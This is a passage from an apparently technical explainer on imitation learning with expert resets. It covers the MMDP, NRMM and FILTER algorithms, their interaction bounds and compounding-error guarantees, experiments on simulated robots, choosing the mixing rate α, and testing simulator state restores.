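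The second 20σ² assumes a separate episode for each time step. If one episode supplies all ten steps, as it usually would, the errors reinforce each other and the variance rises to 2H²σ² = 200σ², still about a quarter of the suffix figure. The proof covers only the extremes of full independence and full dependence, but Swamy and colleagues also found whole-episode training better in practice and used it in all their implementations.

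The learning curves published by Swamy and colleagues count only the interactions used to train the policy and leave out the episodes used to train the discriminator. Each round of their experiments used 5,000 interactions for the policy and then four complete episodes for the discriminator. Episodes could last 1,000 steps, so the discriminator could need up to 4,000 further interactions per round.

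Swamy and colleagues also collected the extra episodes for their standard IRL baseline, which keeps the comparison even. However, standard IRL could have reused its training episodes, because those already begin at the normal start. If every step matters, the comparison should include the discriminator's episodes.

### The interaction bound

For one stage of MMDP, or one round of NRMM, Swamy and colleagues bound the number of interactions by

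O( log(|Π||F|/δ) · H³|A|² / ε² )

Here |Π| and |F| are the numbers of policies and candidate rewards, and ε is the allowed error in solving that stage or round. δ is now the probability that the estimates miss this accuracy, not the reward player's regret. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of samples needed to estimate an average. Its factors have separate origins:

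- The logarithm appears because the same rollouts must give an accurate score for every combination of a policy and a reward. Doubling the number of policies only adds a constant to it.
- Two of the three factors of H come from the size of the totals. A sum of up to H rewards has a range proportional to H, and the number of samples grows with the square of the range.
- The third factor of H is the length of a rollout, which can take up to H interactions.
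- |A|² comes from the importance weights, which can be as large as |A| and widen the range by that much. The proof prints the largest weight as 1/|A|, but this is a slip: a deterministic policy's probability of 1, divided by the random policy's 1/|A|, is |A|.
- 1/ε² means that halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

In the tree, |Π| and |F| are both 4^H. With H = 10 and δ = 0.05 at each stage, the natural logarithm is about 30.7. If the hidden constant is 1 and ε is 0.1 at each stage, one stage takes up to 30.7 × 1,000 × 16 × 100, or about 49 million interactions.

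| | H = 10 | H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for one stage of MMDP | 49 million | 750 million |
| Bound for all H stages | 490 million | 15 billion |
| Leaves in the tree (4^H) | 1.05 million | 1.1 trillion |
| Interactions to try every leaf | 10.5 million | 22 trillion |

With these settings, the bound is about 47 times what trying every leaf requires at H = 10, but about 1,500 times smaller than what trying every leaf requires at H = 20. The two cross between H = 13 and H = 14. Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 multiplies the bound by about 30 and the exhaustive search by about two million.

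The proven speedup is therefore asymptotic. As the horizon grows, the interaction needed for learning increases far more slowly with expert resets than without them, but the bound does not guarantee a speedup on short tasks.

The bound is also much larger than the number of interactions actually needed. The ten-step tree took 220 interactions with a fixed reward and one try per action, or about a thousand with random actions. The bound is larger because it also has to hold for tasks with random transitions and with rewards at every step.

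Part of the excess is avoidable. The payoff in MMDP's game is already divided by H, but the proof uses the range of the undivided payoff. If ε refers to the divided payoff, as it does in the performance guarantee, two of the three factors of H are unnecessary. Removing them reduces the total at H = 10 to about 4.9 million interactions, which is more than the number of leaves but about half the number of interactions needed to try them all.

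However, an ε of 0.1 is not very accurate. The final gap to the expert can be as large as εH², which is 10 at H = 10, in a tree where the expert scores only 1. Reducing that limit to 0.5 requires ε = 0.005 and 400 times as many interactions. None of these figures is a suitable budget for a real project.

NRMM has no fixed number of rounds, so its total is N times the bound for one round. Swamy and colleagues expect the average regret to fall as 1/√N on many problems, and as log(N)/N on some. If it falls as 1/√N with a constant of 1, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes 100 rounds.

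### One policy or H policies

MMDP is attractive when the horizon is short because it finishes after H stages, each a one-step decision problem. NRMM needs a no-regret update, and it isn't clear in advance how many rounds it will take.

Separate policies can also solve tasks that a single one cannot. In one of Bagnell and colleagues' tests, a robot had to reach a goal in a hallway where all the middle cells looked the same. No fixed, deterministic rule from observations to actions could reach the goal from both sides. PSDP found a sequence of policies that moves right long enough to clear the left half of the hallway, then moves left. It took 21 steps in total, compared with 18 for the best robot with unlimited memory. A single policy can gain some of this flexibility if it takes the time step as an input, which Ross and Bagnell allow.

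Each separate policy trains only on resets from a single time step. With 25 demonstrations of a 1,000-step task, π₅₀₀ has only 25 starting states, whereas NRMM can learn from all 25,000. A separate policy may also face states it never trained on if the robot falls behind the expert. In the maze, a robot that is one step late stands at step 6 on the cell where the expert stood at step 5. If every demonstration follows the same route at the same pace, π₆ has never trained on that cell, even though π₅ has.

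Swamy and colleagues did not implement MMDP in their experiments, because the tasks could last 1,000 steps. MMDP also needs a fixed horizon. For tasks without one, *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) adapts PSDP to an infinite horizon and compares its performance bounds with those of conservative policy iteration, but it assumes the reward is known. NRMM is the more practical starting point for most robot tasks.

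### Actions and suffixes in practice

Uniform random actions work in a tree with four choices, but |A| is infinite for a robot that can apply any torque. Restricting the torques to a coarse grid does not help much, because eight motors with three torque levels each still give 3⁸ = 6,561 actions, which makes |A|² about 43 million.

If there are few actions, the learner can avoid importance weighting by returning to the same state to try each one, as Bagnell and colleagues do with two actions. This replaces |A|² in the bound with |A|. Ross and Bagnell call uniform exploration simple and effective but inefficient, and they suggest borrowing bandit methods that choose more informative actions.

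For continuous actions, Swamy and colleagues use Soft Actor-Critic for walking and running, and TD3+BC for mazes. Both algorithms learn to predict the value of any action in any state. They mostly explore close to the policy's current choice, so they don't need to draw uniformly from all torques. The interaction bound does not apply to them because its proof depends on a finite set of actions and on uniform draws from that set.

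These implementations also use more of each rollout than the theory does. In the theory, a rollout from step t provides one training example, for the action taken right after the reset, which is wasteful because the learner may run for hundreds more steps. Ross and Bagnell mention this as a practical limitation of any method that estimates values from rollouts. Standard value-learning algorithms instead improve the policy at every state in the rollout.

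Swamy and colleagues also use the whole suffix, and acknowledge that this could worsen their performance bounds by a factor of H. Their guarantee depends on the error at the expert's states, but only the first state of each suffix is sure to come from the expert's distribution. If a suffix has H states and the average error over them is ε, the error could be Hε at the first state and zero at the rest. They report that the benefit of using the whole suffix often outweighs this risk.

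One can detect the problem by logging the value function's prediction error separately for the states right after a reset and for the rest of the suffix. If the error is much larger right after a reset, the program can sample those states more often during training.

### Too few demonstrations

Both algorithms treat the expert state distribution as known, but in practice they have to approximate it with a limited number of demonstrations. In the maze, the expert takes a detour in 30% of episodes. The probability that no demonstration includes the detour is 0.7² = 0.49 with two demonstrations and about 0.03 with ten. If none includes it, the learner never starts on the detour, and the discriminator treats those cells as ones the expert never visits.

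Swamy and colleagues avoided the issue by giving every learner 25 demonstrations. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* analyses the case of limited data and finds an additional error of about H · √(log(|F|/δ)/n), where n is the number of recorded state-action pairs. Halving this error takes four times as much data, and more training in the simulator does not reduce it. The formula is somewhat optimistic because it assumes the pairs are independent. Consecutive steps of one demonstration usually resemble each other, so a hundred steps from one episode contain less information than one step from each of a hundred episodes.

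The amount of data a task needs varies widely. In the same paper's experiments with limited data, the smallest datasets from which the baseline IRL algorithms could still learn were 50 state-action pairs for a simulated four-legged robot, 100 for a humanoid and 600 for a one-legged hopper. The humanoid has by far the most complicated body of the three but needed fewer pairs than the hopper, so a designer cannot judge how much data a task needs from the robot's complexity.

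The designer can hold back a few demonstrations to test whether the learner can continue from expert states it didn't train on. After training, the designer resets the learner to states from the held-out demonstrations and to training states at the same time steps, then compares its scores under a fixed reward. If it scores much lower from the held-out states, it has probably overfit to the training states.

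Swamy and colleagues suggest adding states from less skilled behaviour to the reset distribution when more demonstrations are unavailable, while still training the discriminator only on the expert's data. They conjecture that similar guarantees would hold.

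## Compounding errors, and mixing in ordinary starts to limit them

MMDP and NRMM avoid the long search from the normal start, but their guarantee on the finished policy is weaker. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner trained from the expert's states can fall short of the expert by as much as εH², where ε is the training error and H is the episode length. For standard IRL, which trains on complete episodes from the normal start, the shortfall grows only in proportion to H. At H = 1,000, a common length for simulated robot tasks, the first bound is a thousand times larger if the training errors are equal, but they usually differ because they measure different things.

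### Where the second factor of H comes from

The proof uses the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford introduced in their work on conservative policy iteration. The lemma splits the performance gap between two policies into one term per time step.

Imagine episodes in which the expert makes the first t moves and the learner makes the rest. Let W_t be their average score under a reward f. Then W_H is the expert's own score, J(π_E, f), and W₀ is the learner's, J(π, f). The gap between them is a sum of small changes:

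J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W_H − W_{H−1})

The suffix estimate for the discriminator adds up the same changes. After t − 1 expert moves, the state s comes from the expert state distribution ρ_t. One more expert move before the learner takes over changes the score by the difference between the two players' moves in s, valued by what the learner collects afterwards:

W_t − W_{t−1} = E[ Q_f(s, a_E) − Q_f(s, a) ], with s from ρ_t

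Adding these up over all H steps gives the lemma.

Suppose the robot in the maze follows the expert's route except at the sixth cell, where it turns into a dead end and stays there. On its own it scores 0. It still scores 0 if the expert makes the first five moves, but it scores 8 if the expert makes the first six. So the term for t = 6 is 8 and all the others are zero. In the lemma, the whole gap comes from the wrong turn and none of it from the fourteen steps in the dead end, because the expert never visits those cells.

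MMDP's game at each step measures the corresponding term in the lemma, divided by H. The bound follows in four steps.

1. Let ε_t be the largest value of (1/H) · E[ Q_f(s, a_E) − Q_f(s, a) ] that any f in F achieves against the trained policy π_t.
2. The true reward r lies in F, so under r the lemma's term for step t is at most H · ε_t.
3. Adding the terms gives a gap of at most H · (ε₁ + … + ε_H).
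4. If ε is the average of the ε_t, their sum is εH, and the gap is at most εH².

One factor of H counts the time steps, and the other arises because a single action can change the reward for the rest of the episode.

NRMM draws its time steps at random instead of working through them in order, but the same argument applies with ε as the policy's average regret over the N rounds. The guarantee then holds for at least one of the N policies. If the reward player also uses no-regret updates, its average regret is added to the policy's before multiplying by H², and the guarantee holds for the random mixture of all N policies.

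### A walk along a cliff

The bound is tight, meaning some tasks do lose this much. The usual example is a walk along the edge of a cliff, which Swamy and colleagues used in their 2021 paper on moment matching. At each step the learner can walk on or step off. If it steps off, it stays at the bottom until the episode ends. The reward is −1 for stepping off and for each later step at the bottom, and 0 otherwise. The expert never steps off, so it scores 0. For simplicity, let r and −r be the only candidate rewards.

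Suppose H = 100 and the learner steps off at the first step with probability 0.1 but otherwise walks perfectly. A learner that falls at the first step loses 100, so the average loss is 10. The game at step 1 has value (1/100) × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1, and the games at the other 99 steps have value 0. The average training error ε is therefore 0.001, and εH² = 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, which equals the average loss.

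If ε stays at 0.001 while the horizon doubles to 200, the chance of the same slip can reach 20%, and the loss is 40.

The error can average only 0.001 across time steps and still be 0.1 at the step where it does the most damage. Anyone who trains with expert resets would therefore benefit from logging the error separately for each time step, or at least for the first tenth of the episode.

In standard IRL, the training error is the gap over complete episodes, under the worst candidate reward, divided by H. For the same policy, this is 10/100 = 0.1, and multiplying by H gives 10 again. Both guarantees are correct for this policy, but its training error is a hundred times larger in standard IRL. If training stops once the error falls to 0.001, a learner with expert resets can stop at this policy and lose 10, while a learner with ordinary starts has to continue until it loses no more than 0.1.

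If the walker has a 0.001 chance of stepping off at every step, it loses about 4.9 on average when the horizon H is 100 and about 18.8 when H is 200, whichever algorithm trained it. The loss nearly quadruples when the horizon doubles, so keeping it proportional to H requires the chance of a slip to shrink as H grows. Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that ordinary rollouts do not always prevent compounding errors in tasks where mistakes are permanent.

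### Mistakes the learner can undo

Most mistakes are easier to recover from than a fall from a cliff. The same 2021 paper contrasts the cliff with a small task called Loop, where the goal is to spend time in one particular state. A learner that strays into a state absent from the demonstrations may keep making errors until the episode ends, even though the expert could return in one step. The paper's *recoverability constant* is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to undo an arbitrary mistake. It is 1 in Loop and equals the episode length in the cliff task.

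In the lemma, the learner finishes every episode, so its ability to recover from a wrong action matters more for MMDP and NRMM. Swamy derives a bound of this kind in the thesis. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability 0.001 at each of the expert's states, and no wrong action reduces the episode's total reward by more than 5. Each term in the lemma is then at most 0.005, and the gap over 100 steps is at most 0.5. If a wrong action can reduce the total reward by 100, the same calculation gives a bound of 10.

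Expert resets give the learner little practice at recovering from mistakes. In the versions with proofs, the learner trains only on the first state after each reset, which always comes from a demonstration. The robot in the maze can learn from its rollouts that the dead end has low reward and so avoid the turn, but it gets no training in how to leave the dead end. Implementations that train on the whole suffix give it more practice, because the learner also trains on the unfamiliar states it reaches when a rollout goes wrong.

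### Why not just clone the expert?

Behavioural cloning also has a worst-case loss of order εH², and it needs no simulator. This is a serious objection to an algorithm that may use millions of interactions.

Swamy and colleagues reply that, without rollouts, the game at each step of MMDP could compare only the immediate actions of the expert and the learner. The choice at one step would no longer depend on the policies already trained for later steps. This is in effect behavioural cloning, which cannot distinguish mistakes that compound from those that don't.

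They illustrate the difference with a grid of three rows. At each step the learner moves up a row, moves down a row or stays in its row, and it earns a reward of 1 if it ends the step in either of the top two rows. The expert always stays in the centre row. Suppose the policies for steps 3 to H are already trained and always stay in their row, but π₂ mistakenly moves down with probability εH. Only π₁ remains to be chosen.

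Cloning copies the expert's first action, so the learner stays in the centre row and matches the demonstrations perfectly. But at the second step the learner drops to the bottom row with probability εH and earns nothing for the remaining H − 1 moves. The average loss is εH(H − 1), or 9.9 when H = 100 and ε = 0.001.

MMDP instead tries each possible first move, then follows the later policies to the end of the episode. In these rollouts, moving up is safer because a slip from the top row only takes the learner to the centre row, where it still earns the full reward. According to Swamy and colleagues, MMDP therefore moves up and loses nothing.

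That conclusion holds if the reward is fixed at r while the policies train, as it can be in the dual form of MMDP. In the primal form, however, the reward player chooses a reward at each step, and the theory assumes that whenever f is a candidate, −f is too. Copying the expert's move then gives a gap of zero under every candidate, because the same policies finish both episodes. Moving up gives a positive gap under −r, which favours the bottom row. The learner in the primal form therefore copies the expert's move and loses the same 9.9 as cloning.

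Even so, the primal form has one advantage over cloning: it weighs mistakes by their consequences. When MMDP trained π₂, a move down from the centre row would have lost 99 under r, so the game would have produced a strong training signal against it. Cloning counts the same move as one wrong label, no worse than a harmless mistake. If the policy class or the training budget is too small to get every action right, this weighting focuses training on the mistakes that lose the most reward.

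The weighting is only as good as the reward class. If F contains a function that rewards the centre row alone, moving up looks as bad as moving down. Swamy similarly writes in the lecture slides that telling which mistakes matter requires both interaction and information about the rewards that might apply. A large neural discriminator can penalise almost any departure from the demonstrations, so a designer who knows that some departures are harmless should restrict the discriminator to functions that don't penalise them.

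The advantage also disappears on the cliff, where the agent has no safer row to move to and cannot get back after a slip. The same happens if the cloned policy hardly ever slips, since it leaves almost nothing to correct.

That last case may be common. Swamy discusses work by Foster, Block and Misra, who argue that when the expert is realizable, meaning the learner can copy it exactly, compounding errors are milder than earlier theory suggested and interaction does not reduce the number of expert trajectories the learner needs. Li and Zhang later showed that interaction does reduce the number of individual actions the expert has to label, by an amount that grows with H. Counting actions is natural when a person corrects a robot's actions one at a time, but it matters less to someone who already has a set of recordings. Swamy answers that the thesis is mostly about experts the learner cannot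 copy exactly, where compounding errors are in general unavoidable.

Swamy and colleagues say on their project page that expert resets lead to compounding errors in far fewer circumstances than cloning. The three-row grid makes that plausible, but they do not measure how often errors compound under either method. With a realizable expert, plenty of demonstrations and little noise, cloning is worth trying first because it takes very few resources to run.

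### FILTER: some episodes from each start

Expert resets avoid the search but give the learner little practice at acting on its own from the beginning. Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets), combines these resets with ordinary starts, which provide that practice but require the search.

FILTER modifies NRMM by mixing expert resets with ordinary starts. With probability α, it begins a training rollout by resetting the learner to a demonstrated state from a random time step. Otherwise, the learner starts normally and follows its current policy, so it trains on the states that its own behaviour leads to. The discriminator still trains on complete episodes, as in NRMM.

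FILTER is exactly NRMM when α = 1 and close to ordinary primal IRL when α = 0. Swamy and colleagues expect the α = 0 version to share primal IRL's properties, including worst-case exponential search and a final gap that grows only linearly with H. α can also stay fixed between these values or fall from 1 towards 0 during training. A falling α is meant to let the learner find a roughly correct policy quickly and then refine it from the normal start.

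Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 changes the training data a lot. With H = 1,000 and a uniformly random time step, one expert reset in a thousand lands on the first step, on average. So with α = 1, about five rollouts in 5,000 begin where every real episode begins, compared with about 2,500 with α = 0.5.

With α = 0.5, half of the rollouts begin from ordinary starts, but they supply two-thirds of the interactions if every rollout runs to the end. This is because a full episode takes 1,000 interactions, while a rollout from a random point in a demonstration takes about 500 on average. The share changes if episodes end early. For example, an untrained walking robot that starts from rest may fall within a few dozen steps, which ends the episode.

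### What the guarantee for FILTER says

Swamy and colleagues show that at least one of FILTER's N policies has a gap to the expert of at most

min( εH², ε_RL · H )

Here ε is the same error as in NRMM, the policy's average regret on the expert's states. The other error, ε_RL, is measured over complete episodes from the normal start. It is found by taking the learner's largest shortfall from the expert under any candidate reward in each round, dividing it by H, and averaging over the rounds.

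With H = 100, ε = 0.001 and ε_RL = 0.03, the bound is 3, the smaller of 10 and 3. If further training from expert states cuts ε to 0.0001, the bound drops to 1, even if nothing else improves.

The ε_RL · H bound holds almost by definition, because this term is the learner's average shortfall under the worst candidate reward, and the shortfall under the true reward cannot be larger. The bound therefore does not show how many interactions FILTER needs to make ε_RL small, or which α gets there fastest. The formula combines the guarantees for NRMM and standard IRL without showing that a mixture beats either of them.

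It is hard to prove more because FILTER trains on a mixture of two sets of states, and a low error on the mixture does not imply a low error on each set. Training error here is measured relative to another policy, so it can be negative. Suppose the learner does better than the comparison policy by 0.05 on ordinary starts and worse by 0.05 on expert starts. With α = 0.5, its error is zero on the mixture but 0.05 on the expert's states. With H = 100, the term εH² is then 500, which is more than any policy could lose.

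Researchers who study learning across different data sources have a standard way to bound such differences, based on how much two models from the same class can disagree on one set of states while agreeing on the other. Neural networks are usually flexible enough to disagree almost completely, which makes the bound uninformative. Swamy and colleagues note that others in the field have met the same problem without solving it.

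As a possible remedy, they suggest training a separate discriminator on episodes from each kind of start and using whichever gives the learner the worse score. The learner could then no longer offset failures on one set of states with successes on the other. They leave this for future work.

Later papers seek stronger guarantees in other ways. Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues build on MMDP and NRMM in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, aiming to avoid both the search and the quadratic loss. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* extends the analysis to experts the learner cannot copy.

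### The 2023 experiments

Because the theory establishes so little about intermediate values of α, the case for FILTER depends largely on experiments. Swamy and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks. Three were locomotion tasks from the PyBullet suite, in which a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "half-cheetah" learn to move forward. In the other two, a four-legged "ant" robot has to cross a large maze.

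Swamy and colleagues trained the locomotion experts by reinforcement learning on the true reward and gave every learner 25 demonstrations. With that much data, plain behavioural cloning already matches the expert on these tasks. To make the tasks harder, they added noise by having the simulator sometimes replace the learner's chosen action with a random one. The demonstrations contained no noise, so the learner kept ending up in states that the expert had never shown it how to handle. The mazes had no added noise.

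The comparison included four methods:

- FILTER with a discriminator that separates the expert from the current policy.
- FILTER with a discriminator that separates the expert from all past policies combined.
- A standard IRL baseline, equivalent to the all-past-policies version of FILTER with α = 0.
- Behavioural cloning.

The standard baseline improved on the original GAIL with a more efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, a different measure of the distance between expert and learner, a penalty to keep the discriminator smooth, and an update rule that helps the learner and discriminator converge. FILTER used the same improvements, so they do not explain its advantage over the baseline.

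Swamy and colleagues ran each method with 10 random seeds and plotted the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Both versions of FILTER found strong policies significantly faster than the standard baseline on four of the five tasks and beat cloning on four of the five. The two versions performed about equally well, and the researchers recommend trying both.

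The project page describes the speedup from expert resets as remarkable on the mazes and moderate on locomotion. This fits the theory, since expert resets should help most where the search is hardest. On the mazes, Swamy and colleagues also reported the best results they knew of for any algorithm without access to the reward. Their cloning baseline there scored well above the figures in earlier papers, which made it harder to beat than usual.

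The locomotion results are clearer evidence for resets, because the standard baseline differs from one version of FILTER mainly in the value of α. The maze results are harder to interpret. FILTER, the baseline with expert resets, scored zero in later maze tests by Ren and colleagues. They explain that the strongest 2023 maze results had also used hybrid training (training on expert and learner data together), which the original paper does not mention.

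None of these tasks directly tests the exponential speedup. Testing it would require counting the interactions each method needs as the horizon H grows, on a series of tasks that differ only in H. The experiments support the more modest claim that resets can make a well-tuned IRL system learn faster on continuous control tasks, which is probably more useful to someone with a robot simulator.

### Which α worked best

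On the locomotion tasks, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the mixture helps the learner connect its starting position to the states it sees after a reset. A runner has to accelerate from a standstill before it can copy the expert's stride, and expert resets mostly place it in mid-stride.

On the mazes, α = 1 worked better than lower values. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploring a maze, where a learner that starts at the entrance may go a long time without seeing any useful part of the route. They also tried a schedule that changed α during training. It did not beat a fixed α = 0.5, but they think such a schedule might help on other problems.

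From these results they draw the rule that α should be higher when exploration is harder. It is a sensible starting point, but the two groups of tasks differed in more than the difficulty of exploration:

| | Locomotion | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions added | Yes | No |
| Learning algorithm | Soft Actor-Critic | TD3+BC |
| Best α | 0.5 | 1 |

The noise could explain part of the difference. A learner that the simulator keeps knocking off balance needs to practise recovering, and the noise-free demonstrations contain no examples of recovery. Rollouts from ordinary starts pass through more of the states where it needs that practice. TD3+BC adds a term that keeps the policy close to recorded actions, which may steady the learner at the start of an episode and reduce the need for ordinary starts. Hybrid training could have a similar effect, so α = 1 may be too high for a maze learner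 that uses neither method. Varying the noise and the difficulty of exploration separately would settle this, but Swamy and colleagues did not run that experiment.

### Setting α, and noticing when it is too high

For a new task, α = 0.5 is a reasonable first choice. If the budget allows, short runs with α at 0, 0.5 and 1 are also worthwhile. All three should use the same total number of interactions and be compared only on scores from the task's normal start, because the finished policy will start there.

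A learner trained with too many expert resets plays well when it starts from the expert's states and badly when it starts normally. A training curve averaged over training rollouts may not show this at all, because with α = 1 nearly all rollouts begin partway through a demonstration.

To check for the pattern, one can freeze the reward and run the policy from the normal start and from demonstrated states at several time steps, say 200, 500 and 800 out of 1,000. The raw totals are not comparable, because a rollout from step 800 has only 201 steps left to collect reward. Instead, one can subtract each total from the expert's total over the same steps and divide by the number of steps. If the learner falls short by 0.02 per step from each of the demonstrated states but by 0.4 per step from the normal start, it has learned the later parts of the task but cannot reach them on its own.

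The fix depends on how the learner fails. If episodes from the normal start fail within the first few steps, the learner may lack practice there, and drawing more resets from the early time steps may be enough. If the learner begins well but later drifts away from the expert's states, it needs a lower α so that it trains on the states it drifts into. If a single slip ends the episode, as on the cliff, practice at recovering won't help, and the extra training should focus on the state where the slip happens.

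If the learner does well from late states but improves only slowly from earlier ones, the search is still the bottleneck and α should go up.

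## Where a resettable simulator is needed, and how to check for one

MMDP, NRMM and FILTER all start some training rollouts partway through a demonstration, so they need an environment that can be reset to states from the demonstration. Some environments can only start from their usual initial states. Others appear to support resets but restore only part of the state, which is harder to notice because training continues without an error.

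### Kinds of access

Theorists classify environments by where a learner can begin an episode. In the doctoral thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025), the kinds of access that involve acting in an environment are:

- With *normal starts only*, the learner runs a policy from the task's usual start and sees the resulting episode.
- A *local simulator* can also return to any state that the learner has already visited.
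- With *resets from a fixed distribution* μ, the learner picks a time step and receives a random state from μ for that step. It cannot choose the state or return to it later.
- *Hybrid resets* let the learner draw states from μ and also return to any state it has seen.
- A *generative model* accepts any state and action, and returns a reward and a next state.

This order from weakest to strongest is only rough. A generative model can do whatever a local simulator can, but it doesn't show which states are worth starting from. For example, choosing a walking robot's joint angles and velocities at random will mostly produce states in which the robot is about to fall over.

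Expert resets draw the starting state from a fixed distribution μ, which is the expert's state distribution. The proofs for MMDP and NRMM require only these resets. In practice, a program that stores the demonstrations as full simulator states can load the same state repeatedly, and can usually save and reload the learner's states too. Most people who have expert resets therefore also have hybrid resets.

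General theory requires more of μ than expert resets provide. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) measure the quality of μ by *concentrability*, the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a state to how often μ starts there. Kakade and Langford's guarantee uses this ratio for an optimal policy only, but here it is taken over every policy in Π. With expert resets, the ratio is infinite if some policy in Π enters a dead end that no demonstration enters. A learner looking for the best policy in Π needs μ to cover every policy in Π because the best one could go anywhere. An IRL learner only has to match the expert, and the expert's states cover the expert's policy perfectly.

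### Where resets exist

Physics engines and game emulators usually support resets. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) points out that many of the field's best-known benchmarks run in simulators, yet almost all research on algorithms assumes that episodes begin only from the normal starting states. Software inside a virtual machine is also easy to reset, because a program can take a snapshot of the whole machine.

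*DeepMimic* (2018), a paper on simulated characters, notes that physical robots are much harder to reset. A person can return a robot arm to a recorded pose and put a cup back where it was, but nobody can put a running robot back in mid-stride at full speed. A tutoring system cannot return a student to the moment before a bad explanation, because the student remembers it. A live online shop cannot undo an order it has shipped. A test copy can be resettable, but it lacks real customers. Without resets, the remaining options are to train on expert and learner data together or to reset inside a learned model.

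### What the demonstrations must contain

A reset needs everything that affects what happens next. MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a chapter in the documentation of a widely used physics engine, lists what that includes:

- positions and velocities
- the activation of actuators such as simulated muscles
- stored control and sensor values, if the model has delays
- the clock and the state of any plugins
- current controls and applied forces
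- the previous step's accelerations, which the engine uses as a first guess when it solves for contact forces.

Two simulations of the same model produce identical output if all of these match. The first guess hardly affects a single step, but small differences grow exponentially in many physical systems, so leaving it out can still lead to a different trajectory.

Demonstrations often contain less than this:

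| What the demonstrations record | How to get reset states |
|---|---|
| Full simulator states | Load them directly |
| Starting state, random seed and all actions | Replay the actions once and save the full state at every step |
| Positions only | Estimate velocities from successive positions |
| Camera images only | Reconstruct the positions first, or do without expert resets |

*DeepMimic* computes the target velocities for its reward from successive poses, and the same calculation can supply velocities for a reset. However, this calculation amplifies measurement errors. At 30 frames per second, an error of 0.01 radians in each of two successive joint angles can produce a velocity error of 0.6 radians per second.

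### Testing a restored state

A restored state should lead to the same future as the original. Three tests check this, each covering a different source of error:

1. Save the simulator's state during any run, including the random seed, and play 100 fixed actions. Then reload the state and play the same actions. If the results differ, the simulator's own save function is incomplete.
2. Load a demonstrated state, play the expert's recorded action, and compare the result with the next recorded state. Repeat this for a few hundred states from all parts of the episode. A large error after one step means that something is missing from the recording.
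3. Replay a run from its normal start to step t, and let a fixed policy finish the episode. Do this many times with different random seeds after step t. Then do the same after loading the saved state for step t, and compare the average scores.

The third test matters because the learner needs the right average score, and exact agreement over a long rollout is often unrealistic. An error of one part in ten million that grows by 10% per step becomes as large as the value itself after about 170 steps. Two rollouts can therefore end in different states even though the restore was good enough for training.

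Training should use a fresh random seed after each reset. If the program also restores the recorded seed, the learner is trained on the same noise every time. A simulated drone could then learn to lean into a gust of wind before the gust arrives, which would not help in a new episode.

Reset functions can also have side effects. *Checkpoints and simulation state*, in the documentation for another physics engine, Genesis World, distinguishes a snapshot from a checkpoint. A snapshot holds positions, velocities and a few other quantities. A checkpoint also holds contacts, control inputs and the solver's stored results, and the simulation replays exactly from it. Loading a snapshot into a scene with different objects or settings can silently corrupt the state.

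Loading even a valid snapshot can cause two problems for these algorithms. It sets the simulation clock to zero, so a policy that takes the time step as an input would treat a snapshot from step 500 as the start of the episode. It also makes the snapshot the scene's default start. If FILTER runs with α = 0.5 and uses the plain reset function for its ordinary starts, those rollouts will begin from the last demonstrated state it loaded, so nearly every rollout will start from an expert state, as if α were 1.

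### How a partial restore corrupts value estimates

Suppose the maze's exit is behind a locked door, and the expert picks up the key on the third cell. The expert still reaches the exit at step 13 and scores 8. Both the demonstrations and the policy's observations include the robot's cell but not whether it has the key.

A program resets the robot to the expert's cell at step 8, but without the key. The expert's route now scores 0 because the door stays shut, while a longer route around the door reaches the exit three steps later and scores 5. The learner therefore picks the longer route even in real episodes, where it has the key, and scores 5 instead of the 8 it would get on the expert's route. More rollouts don't help, because they only estimate the wrong value more precisely.

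If the policy can observe whether it has the key, it learns what to do without the key but gets no practice in the states it will actually encounter.

Missing velocities have a similar effect on robots. If a program restores a running robot in mid-stride with zero velocity, the expert's next push may knock it over. Training then gives that push a low value, although it was the right action at the expert's speed, and favours actions that keep a stationary robot upright.

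In NRMM and FILTER, the discriminator trains on complete episodes from the normal start, so a bad restore does not corrupt its data directly. However, the learner may score well after resets and badly from the normal start, which also happens when α is too high. Lowering α would reduce the damage, since a bad restore does not affect episodes from the normal start, but it would also hide the cause, so it is better to test the restore before tuning α.

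### Early demonstration resets, with a known reward

Researchers used demonstration resets for tasks with a known reward well before Swamy and colleagues brought them into IRL. *DeepMimic* trains simulated characters to reproduce motion clips, such as a backflip, under a handwritten reward for staying close to the clip. Each episode starts at a random moment in the clip, so some start in mid-air, where the character can practise landing before it learns to jump. If every episode started at the beginning of the clip, training would discourage jumping until the character could land, because a failed jump scores worse than standing still.

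The published scores understate how much these resets mattered. The backflip scored 0.791 with resets and 0.730 without them, out of a maximum of 1, when every test episode began from a fixed start. Walking scored 0.980 with resets and 0.981 without. Most of these figures come from single training runs, although the paper reports consistent behaviour across several. Without resets, the character never learned to flip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, which evidently kept it close enough to the clip to earn most of the reward. When comparing imitation methods, it therefore helps to watch the behaviour as well as the score.

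Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, applied resets to an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one demonstration that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Training began near the end of the recording, and the starting point moved earlier whenever at least 20% of the rollouts matched the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game. MMDP uses the same backward order, which reduces the same kind of search. On a toy task with one correct action out of two in each state, this order made training time grow with the square of the number of states instead of exponentially.

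The trained agent scored 74,500 in the full game, more than the demonstration. Training took about 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen could not measure how consistent the method was across runs. The agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the previous action with 25% probability at each frame. On two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall, they found no settings that worked for the whole demonstration.

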